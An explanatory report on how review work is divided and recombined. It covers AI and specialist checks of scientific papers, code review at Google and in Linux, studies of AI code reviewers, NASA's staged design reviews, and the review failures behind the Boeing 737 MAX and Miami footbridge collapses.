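Three single models with the long prompt found 16.7 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics and 47.4 percent in machine learning. The machine-learning papers contained more errors of the second sort, 14 of 45 compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics, but this explains only about a quarter of the difference. With the same mixture of errors as in astrophysics, the models would still have found 39.6 percent in machine learning, so their knowledge of that literature was probably also better. The classification is rough, since one AI model made it in a single pass, but the result fits the idea that a specialist adds most when the generalists lack the specialist's information.

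Claude Code could also have looked up the astrophysics sources, but it never retrieved a cited paper. Like the clinicians who received a reporting guideline, it had a useful resource but was not required to use it, whereas SKEPTHICAL's design requires the lookup.

The benefit to the review as a whole was smaller. SKEPTHICAL found significantly more errors in astrophysics than GPT-5.5 with the long prompt, but its lead over GPT-5.5 with the short prompt was only 1.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. SKEPTHICAL cost about $2.41 a paper and took 24 minutes, while single models with the long prompt averaged 55 cents and about two minutes. Some of its advantage may have come from combining models from three companies.

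The rate of false alarms is a better argument for the specialist checks. On the clean copies, the judges found 2.8 percent of SKEPTHICAL's complaints to be false in astrophysics and 4.0 percent in machine learning. For GPT-5.5 with the short prompt, the figures were 17.1 and 21.4 percent. However, the benchmark used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics module to judge complaints about mathematics, which made up half of all false alarms. The module is unlikely to reject a complaint it has just approved, so the comparison probably favors SKEPTHICAL.

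The specialist modules also missed errors that other parts of the system caught. In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL found 31 mathematical errors, but its mathematics module identified only seven, and the models that read the whole paper found most of the rest. The numbers module identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors the system found, and the citation module identified 11 of the 21 citation errors. When these two modules missed an error, it was usually because no model had selected the faulty statement for checking.

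## Cutting a large software change into small reviews

The specialists in those trials and AI systems usually had access to the whole paper. Large software organisations more often divide the work itself and review each small change to a program separately. The largest also divide responsibility for approving each change.

### Three approvals at Google

Almost every change to Google's code needs three kinds of approval, according to Google's published account of its practice.

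- A peer, often from the author's own team, confirms that the code does what the author says it does and that another engineer can understand it. The peer doesn't decide whether the code belongs in that part of the program.
- An owner of the directory that the change affects decides whether the code belongs there and whether the team can maintain it. The owner doesn't have to check every line, and so relies on the peer to have looked for bugs.
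- An engineer whom Google has qualified in the programming language checks that the code follows the company's style and good practice. Code can pass this check and still do the wrong thing.

In most reviews, though, one person gives all three approvals. An author who owns the directory and has the language qualification needs only the peer's approval, so only one colleague may review the change. Google separates the roles mainly for flexibility. A peer can work through several rounds of comments with the author over several days, and the owner then only has to look over the result quickly.

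Google reports that the first approval matters most and that adding more reviewers soon stops being worthwhile, though it gives no figures. Similarly, teams of four at Lucent found no more defects than pairs, but a lone reviewer did worse than a pair, which counts against relying on one. Google's reviewers have some advantages over Lucent's, since they usually read less code at a time and automatic tests have already removed some faults.

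None of the three approvers is responsible for the design. Google generally requires a separate design review for new projects, and it tells code reviewers not to reopen decisions made there. It also generates many changes automatically, sometimes hundreds at once. Others have already reviewed the process that produces these changes, so Google asks the people who review them to comment only on problems specific to their own code.

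Google limits a small change to about 200 lines, and about 35 percent of its changes affect a single file. *Small CLs*, Google's guide for its engineers (a CL, or changelist, is one submitted change), calls 100 lines reasonable and 1,000 usually too large. Reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. The change's author decides how to split it. Someone adding multiplication and division to a calculator app could submit one change for each operation, or one for the buttons and another for the arithmetic behind them. An author can also put files that need different reviewers into different changes, and the guide suggests telling each group of reviewers about the other change. It advises authors to keep tests with the code they test and to put large-scale renaming or reorganisation in a separate change.

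### The chain of maintainers in Linux

Companies and volunteers develop the Linux operating system together, so no single employer assigns reviewers. *How the development process works*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how changes, or patches, pass up a chain for approval. The kernel, the core of the system, has subsystems such as networking and memory management, and most have a maintainer who decides which patches to accept. Maintainers collect these patches in their own copies of the kernel and ask Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, to merge them into the official version. Some first collect patches from maintainers of smaller areas, but the chain rarely has more than two or three links.

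Only Linus Torvalds can merge patches into the official Linux kernel, but he personally selected 112 of the more than 9,500 in version 2.6.38, released in 2011. He examines some of the others closely and generally trusts the maintainers who sent him the rest. A typical release now contains about 13,000 patches, so his approval mostly reflects that trust.

Individual reviewers also promise very little when they sign a patch with a "Reviewed-by" line. In a draft of the accompanying statement, posted to the Linux kernel mailing list in 2007, the reviewer says they believe the patch is sound but does not guarantee "that it will achieve its stated purpose or function properly". The patch's author remains responsible for fixing problems that appear later.

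The kernel developers partly make up for this division by combining the maintainers' collections before the official merge, in a version called linux-next that previews the next release. Suppose one patch changes how other code must call a central function, while a patch in another subsystem adds a call in the old form. Each could pass its own review, but the combined version may fail to build. Testing the combined version helps less when two patches conflict in a way that no test exercises.

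### Splitting one change into two

Programmers often put unrelated work into the same change, such as a new feature and a reorganisation of the code around it. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019) tested whether separating the two helps the reviewer. They recruited 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students. The participants first became familiar with a small arcade game of about 3,000 lines by adding three features to it. They then reviewed about 100 lines of changes in seven files, which gave one enemy a new behaviour and moved a method shared by all the enemies to a common place.

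The researchers planted three faults in these changes. Half of the participants received everything as one change, and the other half received the new behaviour and the reorganisation as two separate changes. Each group had 14 reviewers, and therefore 42 chances to find a planted fault.

| | One combined change | Two separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
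| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but di Biase and colleagues did not adjust for testing several outcomes. The number of suggestions varied so much between reviewers that the extra ones could be due to chance. Both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well, although reviewers given separate changes thought them better organised.

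In screen recordings, reviewers with the combined change opened fewer of the related files before making a judgment than reviewers with separate changes did, which may explain the false alarms. One reviewer with the combined change complained that only one class used a certain method, but looking at the other classes that used it would have shown the complaint was wrong.

The experiment was too small to show whether splitting a change affects the number of faults found. A rough confidence interval calculated from the published averages runs from a loss of about 0.8 faults per reviewer to a gain of about 0.4, out of three. The combined change was already small by Google's standards, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an author split up 1,000 lines. Each reviewer in the second group read both changes, so the experiment also didn't test giving the halves to different people, who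 might then not see the rest of the work.

Two other studies, both cited by Di Biase and colleagues, are more favourable to small changes. In an experiment by Tao and Kim (2015), students did better on review tasks when a tool had separated unrelated changes, and took about the same time. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) found that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on long and complex ones. But the long changes may simply have been harder, so this comparison doesn't show that splitting a change makes it easier to review.

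The order in which a reviewer reads a change can also affect which problems they find. In *Test-Driven Code Review*, Spadini and colleagues (2019) had 93 developers carry out more than 150 reviews of changes that included both program code and tests. Developers who read the tests first found more of the faults in the tests and about the same proportion of the faults in the program, but they noticed fewer maintainability problems in the program. Reading the tests first seems to have shifted their attention from maintainability to faults in the tests, so a team could choose the reading order based on which kind of problem it most needs to catch.

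### What a small change leaves out

Reviewing a program one small change at a time makes interface faults easy to miss. Suppose ten programmers each add a database query to the same web page, and each query takes a twentieth of a second. No single change is slow enough to reject, but together they delay the page by half a second. Or suppose a programmer changes a function to return a time in milliseconds instead of seconds. The new code may be correct and well tested, while a file the programmer didn't touch still treats the result as seconds. If the design is wrong, every change may implement it correctly, and the reviewers will have no reason to object to any of them.

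Google acknowledges part of this problem. It writes that a series of small changes can be easier to read individually but harder to understand as part of a larger plan, and that some of its engineers dislike the preference for small changes for that reason.

There is little direct evidence on how many faults escape this way, but there is some on how often a reviewer needs to look beyond the changed lines. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private codebases at a large company. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught about half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged, and the rest were found afterwards.

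An AI model classified each bug by whether a reader could see it directly in the changed lines. It judged 46.1 percent of the open-source bugs and 22.8 percent of the company's bugs to be visible this way. Finding the rest required knowing the project, checking other files or running the program. The figures suggest that reading the changed lines alone is inadequate for most bugs, particularly in a large private program. They don't measure how many bugs escaped because reviewers saw too little, since reviewers can open other files and caught many of the bugs in the collection.

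Yang and colleagues then had AI models review the changes and estimated how the features of a change affected the odds of catching its bug. Increasing a change's size by one standard deviation (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds by 0.59, while having the bug visible in the change multiplied them by 2.6. On these estimates, if a reviewer had a 70 percent chance of catching a visible bug, making the change one standard deviation smaller would raise that chance to about 80 percent. If the split also moved the evidence of the bug into a different change, the chance would instead fall to about 60 percent. This suggests that where an author splits a change can matter more than how small the pieces are. However, the estimates come from comparing different changes, so they don't prove what splitting a given change would do, and human reviewers may respond differently.

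Changes that mixed several kinds of files, such as program code, tests and settings, were also harder for the AI reviewers, which supports the advice to separate unrelated work. Changes that fixed an earlier bug were harder too. Yang and colleagues suggest that a reviewer of a fix may concentrate on whether it works and pay less attention to what else it might break.

### Several AI agents on each change

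By 2026, AI models were writing so much code that human review had become a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that the amount of code per engineer at the company had tripled in a year and that reviewers were skimming many changes. In response, the company built a review system that it now runs on nearly every change and also sells.

Anthropic's Code Review system divides the review by kind of error instead of by part of the program. According to its documentation, *Code Review*, several AI agents examine the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different class of problem. A separate step then checks each suspected bug against what the code does and discards false alarms. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments beside the relevant lines. It does not approve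 or block a change, and a review that fails or times out doesn't block one either.

Because the agents can read surrounding code, they sometimes find faults that a reviewer who reads only the changed lines would miss. Anthropic reports that in one open-source storage product, the system found an older bug next to the code under review. The bug was silently erasing stored encryption keys every time the software synchronised. In another case, a one-line change at Anthropic looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service.

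A typical review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. For larger changes, Anthropic offers a version that uses more agents and independently reproduces each bug before reporting it. Anthropic's *Find bugs with ultrareview* gives a default limit of 500 files and 8,000 lines for a programmer's own unsubmitted work. Reproducing bugs can reduce false alarms, but it can't recover a bug that none of the agents suspected, and it could reject a real one, as Lucent's inspection meetings may have done.

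The share of Anthropic's changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16 percent before it introduced the system to 54 percent afterwards. Engineers marked less than 1 percent of the system's findings as incorrect. The system reported findings in 84 percent of changes with more than 1,000 lines and in 31 percent of those with fewer than 50. The larger changes averaged 7.5 findings each, and the smaller ones averaged 0.5.

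These figures show that the system comments often and that engineers rarely object, but they don't include a detection rate. The objection rate may also understate how often the system's comments are mistaken, because an engineer can ignore a mistaken comment without marking it.

The averages also imply fewer findings per line in large changes. Half a finding in fewer than 50 lines is more than one per 100 lines, while 7.5 findings in more than 1,000 lines is fewer than 0.75 per 100. Large changes may contain more routine code with fewer bugs, or the system may miss a larger share of their bugs. Anthropic's figures are not enough to tell which.

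### How many bugs AI reviewers miss

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI reviewers on 174 old changes to open-source Python programs, each of which had introduced a defect that developers later fixed. An AI model had first excluded defects that a reader could not infer from the code. Even so, the best reviewer found only about a third of the defects.

Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review tool from Google, found only 8.1 percent of the known defects, although the AI judges rated 78.0 percent of its comments as useful. Some of its other comments may have identified real bugs, since the researchers counted only one defect per change as known. But a tool that found most of the bugs should also have found most of the known ones. A team that judged the tool by how often developers liked its comments would have had little idea how many bugs it missed.

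Newer models did much better in the study by Yang and colleagues. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had found and 64.2 percent of those they had missed, counting only its first five comments on each change. It cost about $3 per change. The researchers ran it in a general coding tool, so the results measure the model rather than Anthropic's review product.

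The two studies used different models and gave them different access to the code. Pereira and colleagues gave their models the text of the change, while Yang and colleagues let theirs search the whole program. All the defects in *CR-Bench-v2* had escaped the original review, so its results are most comparable to the 64.2 percent. An older model, GPT-5.4, caught 45.4 percent of the escaped bugs in Yang's collection, which suggests that newer models explain much of the gap.

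Part of the recent progress came from models writing more comments. Between February and July 2026, the share of bugs that Anthropic's best model caught in its first five comments rose from 47.7 to 71.9 percent. The share caught in the first comment alone rose from about 36 to 42 percent. The earlier model usually wrote two or three comments and the later one about six. The study didn't count false alarms, so it can't show how much of a developer's time the extra comments would waste.

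*OpenCodeReview* (2026) tested its own review tool against others. One version of the general-purpose agent Claude Code wrote 4,580 comments on 200 changes and found 28.9 percent of the known issues, but only about one comment in 14 was correct by the benchmark's standard. The best configuration of the paper's own tool found 20.0 percent of the issues, and about one comment in three was correct. A team has to decide whether finding more bugs is worth reading so many more comments.

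AI reviewers can add to human review even when they miss many bugs. Together, Opus 5 and the original human reviewers would have caught 82.1 percent of the open-source bugs in the collection. The human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs because the researchers deliberately chose roughly equal numbers that reviewers had caught and missed. The model did worse on the bugs that people had missed, so their misses partly overlapped. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have missed about 14 percent of the bugs instead of 18 percent.

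People and models also tended to notice different things. Human reviewers were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the models were better at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) likewise found that AI reviewers raised only about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised, though this figure measures agreement more than missed bugs.

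AI comments may not help a person find the worst bugs, though. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor issues but no additional severe ones, and saved no time. The comments had drawn their attention to particular places in the code. A team could reduce this effect by having the human reviewer read the change before seeing the comments.

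### Whether more agents are worth the cost

Anthropic has not published a comparison of its team of agents with a single agent on the same changes. Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches using their own setups. Using several agents improved detection by 4.7 percent at more than five times the cost. Asking a single agent to explore more widely, list everything it found and then rank the results improved detection by up to 5.8 percent and cost only 10 percent more. Their agents differed from Anthropic's, but a buyer would have good reason to try better instructions first.

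Software engineer Roman Gushchin had a different experience with Sashiko, an AI system that reviews Linux kernel patches in several stages. The first stage covers the patch's main purpose and any architectural flaws, according to Sashiko's documentation. Gushchin wrote on the kernel mailing list in May 2026 that current models are bad at looking for several kinds of problem at once. After noticing a memory leak, for example, a model may stop checking for errors in how the program coordinates simultaneous tasks. He added that repeating the same review and combining the results also helps, whereas Litvak found no benefit from repetition in psychology papers. Gushchin gave no figures for either effect, so it is hard to tell whether kernel code is different or the models' answers varied more.

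Kernel developers who fix a bug usually name the patch that introduced it, which gives researchers a large supply of bugs that escaped review. *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (Gushchin, 2026) reports that Sashiko found 53 percent of 1,000 recent bugs of this kind. Human reviewers had missed all of them, but only because the sample was limited to bugs that had escaped review. The test therefore shows that Sashiko can add a lot to human review, but not that it could replace human reviewers. Some of the bugs, such as certain performance problems, may be nearly impossible to find by reading code.

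Kernel developers have started to rely on these reviews but disagree about their status. *Development tools* (Corbet, 2026) reports that some maintainers expect patch authors to read and answer Sashiko's comments. In May, Krzysztof Kozlowski proposed changing the kernel's documentation to make clear that only a person can be a reviewer, because a tool can't take responsibility for a review. Corbet also points out that Google pays for Sashiko's computing time and could stop. If people had by then lost the habit of reviewing patches carefully themselves, their names on a "Reviewed-by" line would mean even less than they do now.

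## Faults that lie between the parts

Like programmers who review small changes, engineers who build aircraft, spacecraft and bridges risk missing interface faults. Even a modest share of such faults can cancel out the benefit of giving each reviewer less to examine. But few people can judge structures, software and pilot training equally well, so the engineers still have to divide the work. To compensate, they add reviews of how the parts fit together.

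### Reviewing a design in stages

NASA's systems engineering requirements (NASA, 2023) set the rules for its staged reviews, including what a project must present at the main ones. They remain in effect until July 2028, according to NASA's list of directives. The last column of the table is an inference about which faults a board could catch by examining that material.

| Review | What the project presents | Faults the board could catch |
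|---|---|---|
| System requirements | What the system must do, and how people will work with it | Missing or contradictory requirements |
| System definition | The overall structure, with requirements divided among the parts | A requirement that belongs to no part |
| Preliminary design | A first design, with plans for assembling and testing the system | A concept that can't work, or a connection nobody plans to test |
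| Critical design | The detailed design | Errors of detail that would be expensive to fix after manufacture |
| System integration | An updated assembly plan and the first test results | Parts that don't work together |
| Flight readiness | Complete test results and certification for flight | Problems that earlier reviews missed or left open |

A review takes place when the project is ready, not on a fixed date. The project must first meet the entrance criteria, which NASA's *Entrance and Exit Criteria* defines as the activities and products it has to complete beforehand, including specialists' reviews of individual subsystems. The project must settle each problem with the person who raised it or with a technical authority, an official who checks the project independently of its managers. A subsystem review might catch a battery that is too small for its stated load, while the system review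 should catch one that meets its specification but can't run the computer and the heater at the same time.

The technical team, the project manager and the chair of the review board also agree in advance on what counts as success. For a programme of several projects, NASA recommends that the requirements review check in particular that the programme has documented which project is responsible for each requirement, that its interfaces with other programmes are well defined, and that every undecided item has a plan and schedule for settling it.

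The board, which includes outside engineers, reports to the managers who oversee the project. The technical authority must accept the project's plan for dealing with each problem. Often the project only needs a plan for fixing a problem, so it can pass a review with known problems still open.

After a review, the project corrects its main documents and puts them under formal control, which NASA calls setting a baseline. Any later change needs the same formal approval as the original. The 2023 edition also requires projects to settle the first version of their assembly plan by the preliminary design review. The previous edition required them to update the plan at the integration review but set no deadline for the first version.

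### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed shortly after takeoff, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft, asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had done so. The panel published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Its members came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, and none of the FAA members had worked on certifying the aircraft. The panel had about five months, lacked access to some information and relied on preliminary accident reports.

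Accident inquiries examine only failures, so they don't show how often reviewers catch faults. Investigators don't count the faults the same reviewers caught, or the projects with the same weaknesses that never had an accident. The panel's chair noted that airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and credited the FAA's certification process with a major role in that record. But investigators can establish what each reviewer knew, and when, in more detail than most experiments on review can.

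Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilot. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail, when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing originally needed MCAS to change the force the pilot felt through the control column in tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed the FAA's handling rules.

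MCAS then grew in several steps, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review traced through successive versions of the software requirements.

1. Boeing had already used a form of MCAS on a military tanker, which is partly why its engineers did not regard the function as new.
2. Revision C of the requirements for the 737 MAX covered only high speeds. Boeing's safety assessment dealt with this version.
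3. Flight tests showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds in Revision D. Around the same time, in early 2016, the description of MCAS disappeared from the draft of the pilots' operating manual.
4. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017 with Revision E. The panel found no documented analysis of the software's risks or failures after Revision C.

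Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case for MCAS, so extending the system to low speeds did not require a new safety assessment. The panel's chair wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

A false reading from the angle sensor could make MCAS push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The function did not compare sensors to detect a bad reading, and it had no limit on its authority suited to the danger. Boeing relied on the pilots to correct any mistake. It assumed that they would recognise the problem within one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

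0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice as much movement. The four-second figure came from guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming and how to respond. The panel found no studies to support it, and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the problem. Boeing also concluded that several false activations would be no worse than one, since the crew would return the stabiliser to a safe position each time.

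The faulty sensor could also set off other warnings, which might distract the pilots from the movement of the stabiliser. Boeing's analysis of a false activation did not adequately consider this combination. In a separate analysis of sensor failures, Boeing examined only the case it thought was worst, in which one angle sensor failed completely and the other gave a false reading. It already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. But a false reading from one sensor could now be dangerous too, and it was more likely because it required only one failure.

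### Who knew about MCAS

The information needed to recognise the danger was spread across several groups. The table summarises what the Joint Authorities Technical Review found.

| Group | What it had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's system engineers | The design and the assumptions about pilots | A safety assessment of MCAS as a complete function |
| Boeing's test pilots | Responsibility for judging how systems worked together | A single clear description of MCAS |
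| FAA certification engineers | A summary of the hazard analysis, and briefings for some staff | A clear account of the sensor inputs, the limits and the extension to low speed |
| FAA board responsible for pilot training | A limited account of the differences from the previous model | Enough knowledge of MCAS to decide what pilots should learn |

Much of the fragmentation in the 737 MAX review came from building on an older aircraft. Many of the certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so Boeing described MCAS in pieces across several of them. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but information about it reached groups that had little contact with each other. The FAA received the summary of the hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

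The certification rules also directed attention away from the connection between MCAS and the sensor. For a modified aircraft, reviewers had to examine each change and the areas it affected. The sensor system was unchanged from the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect it, so the sensor system lay outside the review even though it could affect MCAS. The panel recommended that reviewers also examine anything that could affect a change.

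The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules on modified aircraft, and that these rules worked well for separate changes but poorly for their combined effects. During certification, the FAA had raised a related concern that many small differences from the previous model might together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that it had no precedent for counting cumulative effects and that the guidance did not require doing so. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

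The panel believed that if FAA specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have required an issue paper, a formal document for working through an unresolved certification question. Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way, to change the feel of the controls. An issue paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column. The panel was judging with hindsight, but recognising that the use was new would have been enough to start a closer examination, without anyone having to predict the accidents.

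### Delegation to the manufacturer's staff

The FAA lets some manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. Regulators around the world do the same, because manufacturers have more specialists than regulators do. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. That office assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's aircraft programmes.

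The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the 737 MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that the aircraft met the rules, and it delegated more as the project went on. It at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those as well.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that with adequate engagement and oversight by the FAA, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety." But the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. A regulator can reserve the riskiest items for itself only if it knows which they are, so a poor description of a new function can also lead to a poor decision about who should review it.

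The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the employees who acted for the FAA. These employees had conflicting priorities, and several layers of procedure separated them from FAA engineers. An employee with a concern had to try to resolve it inside Boeing first. Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact with the FAA only for technical questions about an established method of showing compliance, and the employee then had to summarize the conversation for Boeing's unit. The FAA had already interviewed these employees and, as a result, required corrective action over undue pressure.

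Boeing changed MCAS before the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The software now compares two angle sensors, does not activate if they disagree significantly, and activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep. Congress addressed several of the wider problems in December 2020 by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and requires the FAA to check the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates the safety review of critical design features. It also prohibits supervisors from interfering with employees who act for the FAA. In August 2024 the FAA updated its central rule on system safety assessments, a change that an advisory group had recommended in 2001.

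These reforms deal with disclosure, delegation and pressure more directly than with the scope of a review. The panel's most ambitious proposal was to evaluate every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew. Because regulators coordinate their rules on modified aircraft, the panel advised the FAA to develop this approach with its foreign counterparts.

### The bridge at Florida International University

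On March 15, 2018, a 174-foot span of an unfinished footbridge fell onto a busy road in Miami, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined both the design and its review. Its report, *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018* (2019), describes a fault at a joint between parts of the bridge.

The bridge was a concrete truss, in which diagonal and vertical members connected the walkway to a canopy above it. Most truss bridges have a row of members along each side. This one had a single row down the middle, so the failure of one member could bring down the span. The designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, underestimated the force on the joint where the two northernmost members met the walkway and overestimated how much it could withstand. The NTSB identified these errors as the probable cause of the collapse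 and the inadequate independent review as a contributing factor.

Florida required an independent review because the bridge was unusual. Under the state's manual, the reviewer had to verify the design with different software and methods, not just check the designer's calculations. FIGG had planned to use another of its own offices, so it had not budgeted for an outside firm. After the state insisted on one, FIGG asked for bids. The engineering firm Louis Berger bid $110,000, and two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger then cut its price to $61,000 and its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

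Although the fee was smaller, the contract still covered the bridge plans as a whole and called for a review that met the state's manual. Louis Berger's original bid had included analysis of the joints, and the applicable design standards required the firm to check the bridge at different stages of construction. But the firm analysed only the completed bridge, as one structure, and the forces within its members. This could show whether each member was strong enough, but not whether a joint could carry the force from one member into the next.

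The reviewing engineer told investigators that the firm's scope did not include the construction stages, and that the firm and FIGG had not agreed on the time and money needed to analyse the joints. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the scope in the contract. The state's manual called for a comprehensive review but did not specifically require the reviewer to check every joint. The NTSB concluded that such a requirement, with a qualified reviewer, might have prevented the collapse.

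Louis Berger nevertheless certified that it had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. The firm was not qualified for this kind of work. Florida's transport department had rejected its application in 2013 because its engineers lacked the necessary experience, but the department's website later mistakenly listed it as qualified. FIGG did not obtain the official letter that would have revealed the error, and the department did not check its own records. The department had also let FIGG submit its nearly complete plans for the span without the reviewer's comments, and so lost an early chance to discover what the review had left out.

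### The repair that nobody reviewed

The joint began to crack on February 24, when workers removed the temporary supports under the span. The cracks grew much worse on March 10, after workers placed the span on its permanent piers and released the tension in steel rods inside the diagonal member. They eventually became more than 40 times wider than engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete.

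FIGG decided to tighten the rods again. A design change would have required an independent review, but FIGG considered that it was returning the span to an earlier condition. The NTSB disagreed, because the span now rested on different supports, the cracks had grown, and part of the joint had moved.

A simple calculation shows why tightening the rods was dangerous. The diagonal member met the walkway at an angle of about 32 degrees. Tightening the rods pressed the member down against the walkway, which helped to hold the joint in place, but it also pushed the joint outwards. The ratio of the outward push to the downward pressure was

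1 / tan 32° ≈ 1.6

FIGG's design calculations had used a friction factor of 1.0, so each ton of downward pressure could resist one ton of sliding force. At that factor, each extra ton of downward pressure from the rods added only one ton of resistance, but it also added 1.6 tons of sliding force. This estimate leaves out the steel bars and other forces in the joint, but an independent reviewer could have made this kind of check quickly.

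Representatives of all the main organisations attended a meeting about the cracks on the morning of the collapse. According to the firm responsible for construction inspection, someone there asked for a review of the repair, including a peer review, before the work began. The work went ahead without one, and the span fell while workers were retensioning the rods and traffic was still passing underneath. Several of the organisations could have arranged to close the road, but none did.

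The NTSB recommended that Florida require reviewers of complex bridges to check the calculations for the forces at every joint, and to prove their qualifications before certifying a design. In 2019, Florida passed a law requiring the transport department to review the plans for any transport project on, over or under its land.

### Four mechanisms and their safeguards

Connections between parts can go unreviewed. The link from the angle sensor to MCAS lay outside the 737 MAX review, and the joints dropped out of the bridge review without a written decision to exclude them. The organiser can prevent this by assigning connections and complete functions as well as parts. For MCAS, one reviewer could have followed the function from the sensor through the computer and the stabiliser to the pilot, including the equipment that Boeing had not changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended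 this kind of assessment for new functions. Reviewers should also state what they did not examine, so that the organiser can compare their reports with a list of connections. A list will omit any interaction that nobody has thought of, so the same panel also called for tests of unexpected situations, such as pilots failing to respond as the designers assumed.

**One fault is an assumption that each side thinks the other has checked.** Boeing counted on trained pilots to deal with a false activation of MCAS, but the FAA board that assessed their training did not know enough about the system to prepare them for it. Designers should record each assumption next to the requirement that depends on it and name someone to verify it. Boeing kept its assumptions in separate papers, and the panel found no obvious process for ensuring that they remained valid. For example, Boeing expected 737 MAX pilots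 to have experience of the previous model, but some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737. *Florida International University Pedestrian Bridge Collapse*, a commentary by a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers, draws the lesson from the Miami case that clear responsibilities matter as much as clear documents.

NASA requires a change made after a review to get the same approval as the original, but someone has to decide what counts as a change. Boeing decided that extending MCAS to low speeds did not need a new safety assessment, and FIGG decided that tightening the rods did not alter its design. In both cases, the organisation that wanted to proceed also decided whether it needed another review. An independent person should make that decision. The panel proposed treating the whole aircraft as affected by a change until the manufacturer shows otherwise. Repeating a full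 review for every small revision would be impractical, so the panel suggested matching the depth of the assessment to the change's effect on the aircraft. Even a change that looks minor would need enough analysis to show that it is minor.

**Pressure on the reviewer.** Boeing employed the people who approved its work for the FAA, and FIGG chose and hired the firm that checked its bridge. Such reviewers need a direct way to reach the regulator without fear of punishment, and enough time and money to do the work they certify. The regulator needs enough experienced staff to examine new or safety-critical features itself. The client or the state could choose a hired reviewer and set the fee, though the NTSB did not recommend this. If the reviewer agrees to a lower price or a shorter schedule, both sides should record which checks they are dropping, and whoever relies on the certificate should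 have to approve the omissions.

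## Combining separate judgments into one decision

An error that one reviewer finds can still be lost when someone combines the reviewers' separate lists or scores into one list or verdict. Software teams usually do this at a meeting, so researchers can measure the losses by comparing the lists reviewers brought with the list the team agreed on.

### What inspection meetings add and lose

Porter and Votta made this comparison in their experiment on scenarios and checklists. At each team's meeting, one member paraphrased the requirements aloud, while the others raised the faults they had already found and looked for new ones. The table gives average results as shares of all known faults in a document.

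| | First found at the meeting | Found earlier but not recorded | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 5.0% | 6.7% | −1.7 points |
| Students | 3.9% | 7.2% | −3.3 points |

At these rates, a meeting of professionals about a document with 42 known faults would find about two new faults and lose about three that reviewers had already found. Porter and Votta found no significant net change for either group. They suggest that faults may have been lost because colleagues talked a reviewer out of a real one, or because the reviewer could no longer remember why a passage had looked wrong. Their teams met a day or two after reading the document, but in practice the wait is often one or two weeks, which gives reviewers more time to forget.

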